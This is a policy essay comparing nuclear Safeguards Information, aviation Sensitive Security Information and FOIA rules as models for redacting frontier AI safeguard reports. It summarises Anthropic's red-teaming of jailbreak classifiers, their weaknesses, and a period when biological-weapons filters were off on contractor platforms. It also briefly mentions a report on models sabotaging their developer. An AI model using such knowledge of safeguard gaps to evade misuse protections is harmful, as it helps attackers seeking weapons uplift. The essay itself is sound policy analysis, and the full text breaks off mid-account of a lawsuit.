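# Nuclear Safeguards Information, Sensitive Security Information and other protected-disclosure rules as precedents for AI safeguard reports

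## What is in an AI safeguard report, and why would part of it be kept secret?

Protected-disclosure rules let an organisation show its security arrangements to some readers and withhold them from everyone else. The United States has such rules for nuclear plants, transport, chemical plants and the power grid, and software engineers customarily report flaws privately before publishing them. These practices all exist because regulators, neighbours and customers want to know that the protections work, but a full account of the protections would also show attackers how to defeat them.

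Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, now face the same difficulty. Their models may be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so the companies use AI safeguards: they train models to refuse such requests, filter inputs and outputs, check account holders and monitor use. In an AI safeguard report, a developer describes these measures, explains how it tested them and argues that they are enough. There is often a full version for authorised readers and a public summary, which is shortened or redacted.

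The word "safeguards" means different things in AI and nuclear policy. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses it for technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In international nuclear law, safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. In the American label "Safeguards Information", the word refers to the physical protection of nuclear sites and materials, such as guards, barriers and alarms. An AI company would class guards and alarms as "security", along with protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

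### The parts of a report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a good example, and is the redacted version of a longer internal document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote it to show that it had met ASL-3, its own stricter standard of protection. In the same month, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument that a hypothetical developer would need to make. The two documents cover mostly the same topics and differ most in how they end.

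Both start from a threat model, an account of who the attacker is and how the attacker would use the AI. Anthropic assumes an attacker who has a basic scientific education, wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and needs dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. If that last assumption holds, a trick that extracts one harmful answer matters little, and the main danger is a "universal jailbreak", a reusable technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic provisionally set aside attackers who could get what they need from a short exchange, and admitted that it had no confident view of how likely they are. The public gets only this outline, and the details of the threat models stay inside the company.

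The report then describes the layers of protection. The first layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block the dangerous ones. In addition, it uses slower monitoring, pays a cash bounty for universal jailbreaks, has contractors watch forums and black markets, and manually vets customers whose legitimate work requires access without the filters. By February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) succeeded the safeguards report, the company had raised the top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000 and de-emphasised the slower monitoring because it had not proved actionable enough.

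The test results come mostly from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards on the developer's behalf. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to release. It used known jailbreak tricks to turn 25 harmful biology questions into about 10,000 disguised versions, and the system blocked 99.7% of them.

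The report should then list known weaknesses, and Anthropic's list is fairly frank. The classifiers now in production are smaller than those tested in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat. Some questions are also easier to jailbreak than others, and an attacker's real questions might be among them. Later testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company had remedies. A developer can disclose weaknesses in this much detail without publishing the jailbreaks themselves.

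The response plan covers what Anthropic does when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. Anthropic expects to adjust its classifiers within one to ten days in many cases, and allows weeks or months for an attack that calls for a new kind of defence. To test the faster response, it took about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the result. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%, but false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

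The last part of a safeguard report is the sufficiency claim, which states that the safeguards are enough. Anthropic made a qualitative claim. It interpreted its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and said that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe. It did make one forecast, that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets an even looser standard, requiring that a high-capability model's risks be "sufficiently minimized" before release. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

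Clymer and colleagues want a number. Their developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests, then records how many of them each red-teamer gets answered after a given number of hours. A separate test measures how much time an attacker loses to account bans, and the developer adds that in. These results go into an "uplift model" with two main ingredients: the chance that a novice succeeds after spending a given amount of time, and how much time novices are willing to spend. Together they yield an estimate of expected harm. The developer calculates it once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the added risk:

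added risk = expected harm with the safeguarded model − expected harm without the model

Before release, the estimated risk has to be below a threshold the developer set in advance. After release, the red team keeps working, and if the estimate rises, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before it reaches the threshold.

This numerical estimate is more rigorous than the phrase "significant obstacles", but it is not obviously easier for an outsider to check. It depends on expert judgement about how weapons projects succeed and on a list of questions a weapon-maker would ask. A developer could hardly publish that list, so the public would see an exact-looking figure that they could not recompute.

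### Three motives for withholding text

Anthropic said at the start of its 2025 report that it had left out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. A developer might also leave out text because it is embarrassing, though no developer would give that reason in print.

Suppose the full version of a safeguard report discloses that the output filter reads only the last 3,000 words of a conversation and cannot be fixed before March. Anyone who reads this could exploit the flaw immediately, and the people harmed would have had no part in writing the report or agreeing to keep it secret. A non-disclosure agreement is a weak defence because it binds only those who sign it. It does not bind a stranger who receives a leaked copy, and it does not by itself entitle a government agency to refuse a request for the copy in its files. Only a law can cover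 those cases, which is the best argument for having one. This information needs protection only until the filter is fixed.

Now suppose the sentence reads, "Training the filter on two harmless examples for every harmful one cut its running costs by 40%." Disclosing that would help rivals and hurt the company's profits, but trade-secret law already lets the company sue over such a loss. There is also little reason to hide the sentence from a regulator or an outside reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

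Commercial text is harder to separate from safety text in practice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies give details of how they build their models only to governments, but give details of risks and safeguards also to independent experts and to other developers that share their own. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave is both part of how the company built it and one of its safeguards.

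A last invented example is the sentence "The safety team asked for a second round of red-teaming, and management refused because it would have delayed the launch." This would tell an attacker almost nothing, but it would hurt the company that wrote the report. That harm is a large part of why safeguard reports are worth requiring, since a company that expects to publish such a sentence has a reason to run the second round. A law that kept such a sentence secret would defeat the purpose of the reports. The presidential order on classified information already forbids officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law.

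Companies sometimes apply different tests to different kinds of sensitive text. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the danger of a model undermining its own developer, Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It removed commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify the exposure. This distinction seems right, because the public's interest in reading the text has to be weighed for trade secrets but mostly not for working instructions for an attack.

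The reason for keeping a fact secret can also change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where some 50,000 people chatted with its models to provide training feedback. Most of these people had been vetted only by outside vendors, and Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of those vendors. Disclosing this while the gap was open would have shown attackers a way to reach the unfiltered models. Once Anthropic had closed the gap, secrecy would mainly have protected the company's reputation, and Anthropic published the information.

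In the same document, though, it blacked out all of a different incident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the draft, and the model's review rated the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and said a more abstract version could have been published. There may have been a sound security reason for the redaction, but an outsider can't tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for severe risks, lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction. The list doesn't include avoiding embarrassment, but it is explicitly open-ended.

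### The legal vocabulary

American law sorts sensitive government information into two broad kinds. One is classified information, which an authorised official has judged would damage national security if released. Its three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To read it, a person must have a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that they need that particular information for a particular task. An official can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a report that a company writes for itself does not become classified just because releasing it would be dangerous.

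Sensitive but unclassified information does not meet the threshold for classification, but its release could still do harm. Congress has passed separate statutes to protect particular types of it, including Safeguards Information and its equivalent for transport, Sensitive Security Information. The access rules differ by type, and readers generally do not need a national security clearance.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and most of the regimes in this field depend on it. That statute must either require the agency to withhold the records or set particular criteria for withholding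 them, so an agency cannot gain the exemption just by marking a document. Any such statute passed since late 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 expressly.

FOIA applies to agencies, not companies, so it covers only the copy of a safeguard report that a developer gives to a federal agency. If no statute protects that copy, the agency would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. The invented sentence about the 3,000-word filter would then be protected as confidential business information, even though the danger of disclosing it is to the public.

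Agencies had invented more than a hundred labels for unclassified material, often with conflicting rules, before President Obama ordered a clean-up in 2010. The National Archives runs the resulting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) programme and keeps a public registry that lists each category and the law behind it. Some categories follow standard handling rules, while others, including Safeguards Information and Sensitive Security Information, keep the special rules that their own laws prescribe. A CUI marking only governs how a document is handled, so an agency still needs an exemption to refuse a FOIA request for it.

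### Judging a claim on part of the evidence

These terms don't settle how someone outside the company can judge a safety claim without seeing all the evidence for it. In its own policy, Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify", with independent checks on what developers claim, and anyone doing those checks needs evidence to examine.

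Publishing evidence lets readers check a report's claims. In its 2025 report, Anthropic graded the answers that successful jailbreaks had extracted against those of a model with no safeguards, and wrote that the unguarded model scored "consistently much higher". It also published the scores, and on the second of the eight questions the jailbreaks scored 4.8 and the unguarded model 4.4. The argument still holds because the other seven questions support Anthropic's claim, but any reader with the table can find the error. Outsiders cannot check the detailed threat model in the same way, even though the choice of which attacks to worry about is based on it.

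Marking removed text helps a little, because readers can see where text is missing, but they still can't tell whether it would change the conclusion. In the February 2026 *Risk Report*, footnotes show where Anthropic cut text "for public safety considerations", and one whole section is missing, including its title. Since July 2026, Anthropic has required its public risk reports to indicate where it removed material.

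The other remedy is to let somebody else read the full version. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for one section of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version containing five passages that the public cannot see, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to flag wherever their conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence. The public now relies on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, so it needs to know who chose METR and what its reviewers were free to say.

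## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control Safeguards Information?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States and the companies that handle radioactive material. It must judge whether a plant's security plan is good enough, and sometimes defend that judgement at a hearing. The plan's details are labelled Safeguards Information (SGI) to keep them from possible attackers. SGI is unclassified, but people must handle it much like classified information, and wilfully breaking the rules is a felony. SGI is a close precedent for AI safeguard reports because it covers a private company's own documents, both in the company's files and in the government's.

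### What Congress allowed the NRC to keep secret

Congress created the Safeguards Information label in 1980, when it added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act, the main American law on nuclear power. The section, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of information that "specifically identifies" the detailed security measures of a company that holds or seeks a licence. It covers measures to protect plutonium, enriched uranium and other radioactive materials, and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety.

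A document on one of these subjects qualifies only if its disclosure is reasonably likely to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national security "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". Lost profits and embarrassment don't count. Of the three invented sentences in the previous section, only the one about the filter that reads just the last 3,000 words would pass an AI version of this test. Unlike the presidential order on classified information, Section 147 does not expressly forbid officials to withhold information to avoid embarrassment, but applying the harm test honestly would have much the same effect.

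Congress also limited how the NRC may use this power. The agency must apply "the minimum restrictions needed". Each time it issues a rule or order under section 147, it must tell Congress what type of information it means to protect, why disclosure would cause the specified harm, and why no lighter restriction would do. It cannot use the section to withhold anything from the congressional committees that oversee it. Under section 146, the NRC can restrict information only as far as some law allows.

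Section 147 refers to FOIA's Exemption 3, so the NRC can refuse a public request for its copy of a protected document. Someone who thinks the label is wrong can sue under FOIA. A federal judge then considers the question afresh, may inspect the document in private, and expects the agency to justify its decision.

Section 147 originally required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on how it had applied each of its SGI rules and orders. That requirement ended in May 2000, about sixteen months before the attacks of September 2001, after which the NRC applied the SGI label much more widely. The NRC still sends Congress a justification when it writes a new rule, but section 147 no longer requires regular reports on how it applies existing ones.

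### What counts as Safeguards Information

The NRC's regulations, in sections 73.21 to 73.23 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, give security managers a more concrete way than a harm test to decide which papers to lock up. Section 73.21 sets the general duty to protect SGI. Section 73.22 has the detailed rules for power reactors, fuel plants and other sites that need the most protection, and section 73.23 has lighter rules for lower-risk information.

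The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what counts as SGI, including a site's whole security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, duress codes, passwords, guard training plans, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. The list also includes the "adversary characteristics document", which accompanies the "design basis threat", the NRC's official account of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The regulations publish the design basis threat but not the supporting document. Anthropic likewise publishes only an outline of its threat model. But the NRC defines the threat for the plants it regulates, while each AI company decides for itself which attackers to plan for.

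For most items on the list, the NRC has in effect applied the harm test in advance to the whole type of document. A security plan, for example, is SGI without anyone having to prove that disclosing it would help a saboteur. Engineering and safety analyses, however, become SGI only if disclosing the particular analysis could cause the harm that the statute describes. This mixture seems sensible, because a list is quick to apply and the case-by-case test covers documents that could not be listed in advance.

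The list covers drawings and alarm layouts only where they show features "not easily discernible by members of the public", so a fence that anyone can photograph from the road is not protected. An AI rule could use the same limit to stop a developer from claiming protection for a refusal message that every user can see.

Information outside the list isn't necessarily public. A commenter on the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the rule that produced most of the current text, wanted the quantities of material named in some licences to be SGI. The agency replied that limits on how much a company may possess generally do not meet the definition, but that it might withhold them anyway if disclosure raised security concerns.

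### When the protection ends

The provision on inspections is the most useful one for AI safeguard reports. SGI covers only the portions of an inspection report or audit that give details of the security system or disclose "uncorrected defects, weaknesses, or vulnerabilities".

Once a plant corrects a defect, information about it may be released, but an assessment must first consider "trending analyses" and how disclosure would affect other companies with similar security systems. The regulation does not explain "trending analyses", but the worry is presumably that a series of old defects would show attackers where plants tend to fail. A report on a faulty type of motion sensor that one plant has replaced could also endanger other plants that still use it. The rule is simpler for investigation reports that contain only general information. The NRC may release them after the corrective action,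 unless FOIA or another law allows it to withhold them.

This rule would protect the description of the 3,000-word filter until the developer fixed the filter in March. An assessor would then ask whether other developers' filters had the same limit. The rule matches secrecy to danger well, because the information stops being secret at about the time it stops being useful to an attacker.

However, the rule sets no deadline for the repair, so a company that delays the work also prolongs the secrecy. It also doesn't say who makes the assessment or when. These gaps matter less in nuclear power, where the NRC can inspect the plant and require a repair that the public knows nothing about. If an AI regulator lacked that power, publicity would be one of the few pressures on a developer to act, and open-ended secrecy would remove it.

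Schedules for moving spent fuel and certain other nuclear materials stop being SGI ten days after the last shipment in the current series. If a company makes twelve shipments between March and November, the March schedule stays protected until ten days after the November delivery. The wait makes sense because the timing of early shipments could help someone predict later ones.

The wait is shorter for lower-risk shipments. Section 73.23, as published by the legal reference site FindLaw, allows release two days after the shipment is complete. It allows release as soon as the shipment has departed if the shipment is "inherently self-disclosing", for instance because it drew extensive news coverage.

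The routes and quantities of nuclear shipments cannot be SGI, because under Section 147 nothing in the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC prohibit their disclosure. A town can therefore find out that spent fuel will pass through, and how much, without learning the day. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the regulation protects "itineraries", which normally include routes.

Shipment schedules are the only items in section 73.22 with an expiry date. Everything else must be removed from the category when it "no longer meets the criteria", but the section sets no schedule for checking this, so an outdated document could stay protected until somebody asks for it. The NRC can remove the designation itself, or someone else can do so with its approval or in consultation with whoever first applied it. They must also check that the released document would not reveal protected details when combined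 with other unprotected information.

### Access, handling and penalties

To read SGI, a person normally has to pass a fingerprint-based criminal records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The person must also be found "trustworthy and reliable", based on a background check or another method the NRC approves, and have an established need to know the particular information. For example, a guard who meets the first two requirements at one plant has no evident need to know the alarm layout of another.

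Some people are exempt from the FBI and background checks because of their jobs. They include federal, state and local officials who plan for security incidents, members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC explained that stopping to fingerprint them would disrupt inspections and oversight, slow communication in an emergency and strain relations with foreign counterparts. They must still have a need to know. Journalists, academics and neighbours of a plant are not exempt, although the NRC can authorise exceptions.

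Each page of a protected document carries the label at the top and bottom. The first page gives the name, title and organisation of the person who decided that the document contained SGI, along with the date and a warning about penalties. Naming that person takes little effort, gives anyone who doubts the label somebody to ask, and may make people label less freely.

The NRC's rule on portion marking, which means labelling each protected passage separately, is weaker because it covers only letters to and from the agency, not their attachments. A security report attached to a letter can therefore be marked "Safeguards Information" on every page without showing which paragraphs are sensitive. Anyone who later wants to release the harmless part has to sort through the whole document.

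The handling rules are detailed. When no authorised person is attending it, SGI must be kept in a locked security container with nothing on the outside to identify the contents. Senders must use two sealed envelopes, one inside the other, and the outer one must not indicate what is inside. The current regulation also restricts electronic work to "stand-alone" computers with no connection to a network that unauthorised people can use. Shredded pieces must be no more than a quarter of an inch wide.

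These duties apply to anyone who produces, receives or acquires SGI, whether or not that person holds an NRC licence, and they continue after an employee leaves. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, the rules therefore bind a stranger who receives a leaked security plan. Violations can bring civil fines, and a wilful violation is a felony punishable by a criminal fine, imprisonment or both.

### How the label grew after 2001

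After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC extended SGI controls mainly through orders, which section 147 lets it issue without first asking for public comment. The orders covered new types of information and companies that had never had to handle SGI. One order, issued in November 2003, took effect immediately and applied to firms that make or distribute products containing radioactive material.

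Some of the new information was less dangerous than a reactor's security plan, so the NRC created lighter handling rules called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006), a draft of the later rule, stressed that this was still SGI and not a second type of information. The conditions for access are now the same in both tiers, but under the lighter rules a locked file drawer is enough for storage, and staff may use an ordinary workplace computer if they protect the file with a password or encryption.

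Until August 2005, the NRC could require fingerprints for access to SGI only through companies that operated power reactors or had applied to. The NRC's first draft of the new rules, published that February, therefore set different background checks for the two tiers. Congress then widened the fingerprinting power in the Energy Policy Act to cover everyone who held a licence or certificate for an activity the NRC regulates, had applied for one, or had given written notice that they intended to apply. An agency that wanted FBI checks on outside reviewers of AI safeguard reports would probably need similar authority from Congress.

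The NRC received 25 separate comment letters on its February 2005 draft and 622 more that were essentially identical. Eleven of the 25 came from utilities and nuclear industry groups, and four from public-interest or watchdog groups. The revised draft of October 2006 drew ten letters, six from industry and none from a watchdog group. The NRC issued the final rule in October 2008, and it took effect in February 2009. The rule wrote the orders' requirements into the regulations, added uncorrected vulnerabilities to the definition of SGI and clarified how people could seek access during hearings.

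The NRC declared that the 2008 requirements were the minimum restrictions it found necessary, as section 147 requires. Outsiders can compare the written rules and argue that one is too broad, but they cannot easily test the NRC's claim because they haven't seen the information the rules protect.

### Asking for a protected document in a hearing

A hypothetical case shows how the access rules work together. A utility applies for permission to store spent fuel beside its reactor. At the licensing hearing, a citizens' group argues that the response force could not reach the stored fuel in time. The best evidence would be the arrival times in the utility's security plan, but those times are SGI.

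The group first asks for the relevant pages. The NRC staff make the first decision on whether it has a need to know, because the utility has already sent its plan to the NRC and both now hold the information. The rule otherwise gives that decision to the originator, here the utility, which is the group's opponent. The staff also have an interest in the matter, since they are reviewing the application.

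If the staff refuse, the group can take the dispute to the presiding officer, the judge or panel in charge of the hearing, who decides whether the group has shown a need to know. This is probably the most valuable part of the access rules, because the presiding officer works within the NRC but belongs to neither the company that wrote the document nor the staff assessing it.

The presiding officer decides only whether these people need this information for this hearing. Whether the information deserves the label is a separate question, which a federal judge can review under FOIA's procedure. The group could lose in court because the arrival times would help a saboteur, and still get access to them in the hearing because it cannot make its case without them.

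If the group wins, access goes to particular people, not to the whole group. Its lawyer and its security consultant would each need the FBI check and the finding of trustworthiness. They would also need a locked security container for the pages and a stand-alone computer for any notes containing SGI, which could be a burden for a small organisation. They could then argue about the arrival times before the presiding officer but could not tell the group's members what the times were. The members would have to trust what their representatives told them, as the public does with METR.

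### What the 2025 and 2026 revisions change

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC, final rules were due within eighteen months, or by late November 2026. As of mid-July 2026, section 73.22 had not been amended since March 2023.

One early change left the SGI rules as they were, though its title could suggest otherwise. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the NRC removed a provision on withholding confidential information that companies submit. That provision was in section 2.390, a different part of the regulations.

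The NRC's new rule on contested hearings may matter more to the citizens' group. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reproduces the agency's 30 October announcement. Hearings that often took years will follow fixed schedules, with most finishing in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. They will start soon after the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The announcement does not mention access to SGI, but on a six-month schedule, an FBI check and a dispute over need to know could take up much of the time in which the documents would help.

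The NRC's proposal that deals directly with SGI, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), came out in June 2026. It says the agency has historically expected people to treat SGI "more like classified information", and calls the present rules on phones and computers "very restrictive". The proposal would let people discuss SGI over commercially available encrypted phone systems without first getting NRC approval for the technology, and view it from networked computers if the information stayed on a secure central system. The NRC says stand-alone computers are a particular burden for companies trying to build security into new reactor designs. AI developers would have the same complaint, since the engineers who maintain the safeguards would need the full version of the report for their daily work.

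The proposal describes no change to the treatment of uncorrected defects, the ten-day limit on shipment schedules or the presiding officer's role. It would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in the standard for protecting SGI during transmission, but the NRC has regarded the two phrases as equivalent since 2016. In July the agency issued *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The proposal was apparently still pending on 22 October, when Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under the executive order.

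The same proposal could also indirectly reduce what the public knows. Current regulations, which anyone can read, require a reactor to have at least ten armed responders, though the actual number at each site is SGI. The NRC wants to replace many such requirements with general performance goals, so it would delete the minimum of ten and let each plant work out how many responders it needs. The plant would have to keep the analysis showing that its choices met the goal and protect it as SGI. The NRC's stated reasons are flexibility and lower costs, and its staff would still review the plans and inspect the plants. But the public would see only the goal, without a minimum number. An AI law that required "significant obstacles" to misuse and let developers keep their reasoning in the full version would give the public just as little to check.

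## How does aviation protect security plans and safety reports?

American aviation has two sets of confidentiality rules. One keeps security plans away from people who might attack an aircraft or an airport. The other protects pilots, mechanics and airlines that report their own mistakes to the government, because many of them would otherwise keep quiet. An AI safeguard report could contain both kinds of information.

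### What counts as Sensitive Security Information

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) began as an aviation label under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to oversee the security of all transport and gave it most of the FAA's security powers, including authority over SSI. This history comes from *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The label now also covers shipping, railways, buses and pipelines.

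TSA's *49 CFR 1520* treats information from security work as Sensitive Security Information if TSA has determined that disclosing it would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, reveal trade secrets or confidential business information, or "be detrimental to the security of transportation". The Department of Transportation's rule, 49 CFR part 15, is nearly identical, but the last test refers to transportation safety in the 2018 edition of the Office of the Secretary of Transportation's *Protection of Sensitive Security Information*.

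This test is much looser than the nuclear one, under which lost profits don't count. An AI version of the SSI test could cover the invented sentence about cutting a filter's running costs by 40%, as a trade secret. In practice, TSA mainly relies on the security test, according to its *Sensitive Security Information*.

The regulation lists sixteen categories, including security programmes, vulnerability assessments, threat information, screening procedures, screeners' test scores, training materials and the technical specifications of detection equipment. The last category is anything else that TSA determines to be SSI under its statute. Information in a listed category is automatically SSI unless TSA has said otherwise in writing, and so is any record that contains it. A sentence about managers refusing to pay for a second test would not qualify as SSI by itself, but it could still be withheld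 as part of a vulnerability assessment until somebody asked TSA to separate it from the protected material.

One category of protected information, the details of security violations, has a fixed release date. If a TSA inspector finds that an airport has left a secure door unlocked, TSA withholds the airport's name, the rule it broke and a description of the violation for twelve months. It then releases them, but never discloses which door it was. During the twelve months, TSA may publish an airline's total number of violations, but not an airport's.

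Unlike the nuclear rule on uncorrected defects, a fixed disclosure date does not reward a company for delaying a repair. TSA can safely set one because it permanently withholds the exact location, and a separate provision protects inspection details that could reveal a vulnerability. After a year, an AI regulator could likewise name a developer whose filter had failed, but keep the working jailbreak secret for longer.

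### Who may read it

Part 1520 binds "covered persons", which include airports, airlines, operators of ships and ports that must have security plans, airline reservation systems, and researchers doing government-funded security work. Their current and former employees and contractors are also covered.

Anyone who gets access to SSI because of a need to know also becomes a covered person. If an airport hires a firm to repair its baggage scanners and gives it the detection settings, the firm and its staff must protect the settings as the airport must. The airport has to tell them about these duties, but the duties come from the regulation and apply whatever the contract says. A similar AI rule would bind an outside tester who read the full version of a safeguard report, along with the tester's employees.

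The Sensitive Security Information regulation covers people who have access under its need-to-know provisions, so a journalist who receives a leaked airport plan does not appear to be a covered person and might not be bound by it. The nuclear rules would bind a journalist who received a leaked reactor plan.

People normally have a need to know if they carry out, supervise or train for government-approved transport security work, or if they advise or represent a covered person on security requirements. Government employees qualify if their duties require the information. An airport's own consultant can therefore read its security plan, but a consultant working for the airport's neighbours normally can't.

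The nuclear rules require most readers to pass an FBI check, while TSA "may" require a background check but often does not have to. A locked desk is enough for storage, and TSA prescribes no particular lock, password or computer system. Part 1520 provides for civil penalties and orders to retrieve leaked material, but not for the criminal penalties that can follow a wilful violation of the nuclear rules. These lighter rules make sense for information that thousands of airline and airport workers need every day. They would suit the routine parts of an AI safeguard report better than a list of jailbreaks that still work.

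### Who decides, and how TSA redacts

Every page of an SSI document carries the label at the top and a warning at the bottom. Unlike the nuclear rules, part 1520 does not require the document to name the person who decided it was sensitive. It also does not require portion marking. Anyone covered by the rule who receives an unmarked document containing SSI must mark it and tell the sender.

Many people can therefore apply the label. GAO's *Clear Policies and Oversight Needed for Designation of Sensitive Security Information* (2005) found that in its early years TSA did not know how many of its own staff were doing so. Removing the label is harder, because TSA or the Coast Guard must determine in writing that the information no longer meets the test. An airport that receives a request under a state's open-records law must send the document to TSA's SSI office rather than black out the sensitive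 lines itself.

GAO described the office's review as a nine-step process. Staff log the request, assign it to a team and check that the record is complete and legible. An analyst marks the SSI on a working copy, and a senior analyst must approve the result before staff produce a version with visible redactions. Staff cannot enter a step in the office's database until they have documented the previous one. If the requester objects, the same office analyzes the document further.

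The office received 490 requests between February 2006 and January 2007. Most came from government bodies, about 30% were under FOIA, and 8% were connected with lawsuits. TSA's records showed that the office answered 92% of requests within its target of seven to fourteen days, which is fairly quick. Central review is slower than letting each airport decide, but it should make redactions of similar material more consistent.

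In section 525 of the 2007 homeland security appropriations law, Congress tried to make the SSI label expire. The provision, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006), requires TSA to release every portion of a requested document that no longer needs protection. SSI that is three years old and no longer current also becomes available on request, unless the department gives a written "rational reason" for keeping it secret or another law exempts it. The legislators who negotiated the provision expected that reason to describe a specific risk to transport.

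TSA officials told GAO that they judged documents by their content rather than their age, and released three-year-old information that no longer warranted protection. They would have done nearly the same without the three-year limit. The limit still helps requesters by making the department explain a refusal, but the department releases information only when somebody asks for it.

Only a federal appeals court, not a trial court, can review a claim that TSA has applied the SSI label wrongly. In the case of former air marshal Robert MacLean, the Ninth Circuit treated even a letter calling material SSI as an order covered by this rule. The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied the same division of authority in April to a challenge involving the No Fly List. In nuclear practice, by contrast, a trial judge can examine a withheld document afresh under FOIA.

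### Access for people suing in federal court

Before October 2006, TSA did not give SSI to opponents in a lawsuit who lacked a need to know, though it showed some to judges in private. Section 525(d) changed that for civil cases in federal trial courts. To get access, a party must show that it has a substantial need for the information in preparing its case and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. The negotiators expected a party to be able to show hardship if no equivalent was available within a month.

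If the party succeeds, the judge issues an order protecting the information, and the party or its lawyer becomes a covered person. TSA can still block access by showing "a risk of harm to the nation", based on a background check or the sensitivity of the information. Any order granting access can be appealed immediately. A recipient who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each violation.

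The check includes fingerprints and a search of terrorism and immigration databases. According to TSA's *Extension of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2024), the agency also asks whether a lawyer is in good standing with the bar and accepts membership of PreCheck, its fast-lane programme for air travellers, as evidence of a comparable check. In 2007 the check took about three weeks after TSA received the forms, fingerprints and fee.

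Few people use this vetting process. TSA's *Intent To Request Extension From OMB of One Current Public Collection* (2024) estimates that seven litigants apply each year, along with 256 others, such as companies bidding for TSA contracts. A scheme for vetting a few outside readers of AI safeguard reports need not be large or expensive.

### Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit

In January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, went to San Francisco airport to fly home. According to her complaint, an airline employee told the police that she was on the no-fly list, and a TSA contractor told an officer to detain her. The police released her about two hours later at the FBI's request. She flew out the next day, but in March she could not board a flight back, and the United States revoked her visa. She sued in 2006.

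In *Order for Production of Items Despite the Assertion of Various Privileges*, Judge William Alsup (2009) had to resolve a deadlock over the evidence. The government would not say whether Ibrahim had been on the list. San Francisco and its police wanted to show that they had acted reasonably on what the contractor told them, but that information was SSI, and TSA would not let them use it in their defence even though they already had it. Two of Ibrahim's lawyers had submitted fingerprints and forms by 9 October 2009 and were still waiting for results on 5 November.

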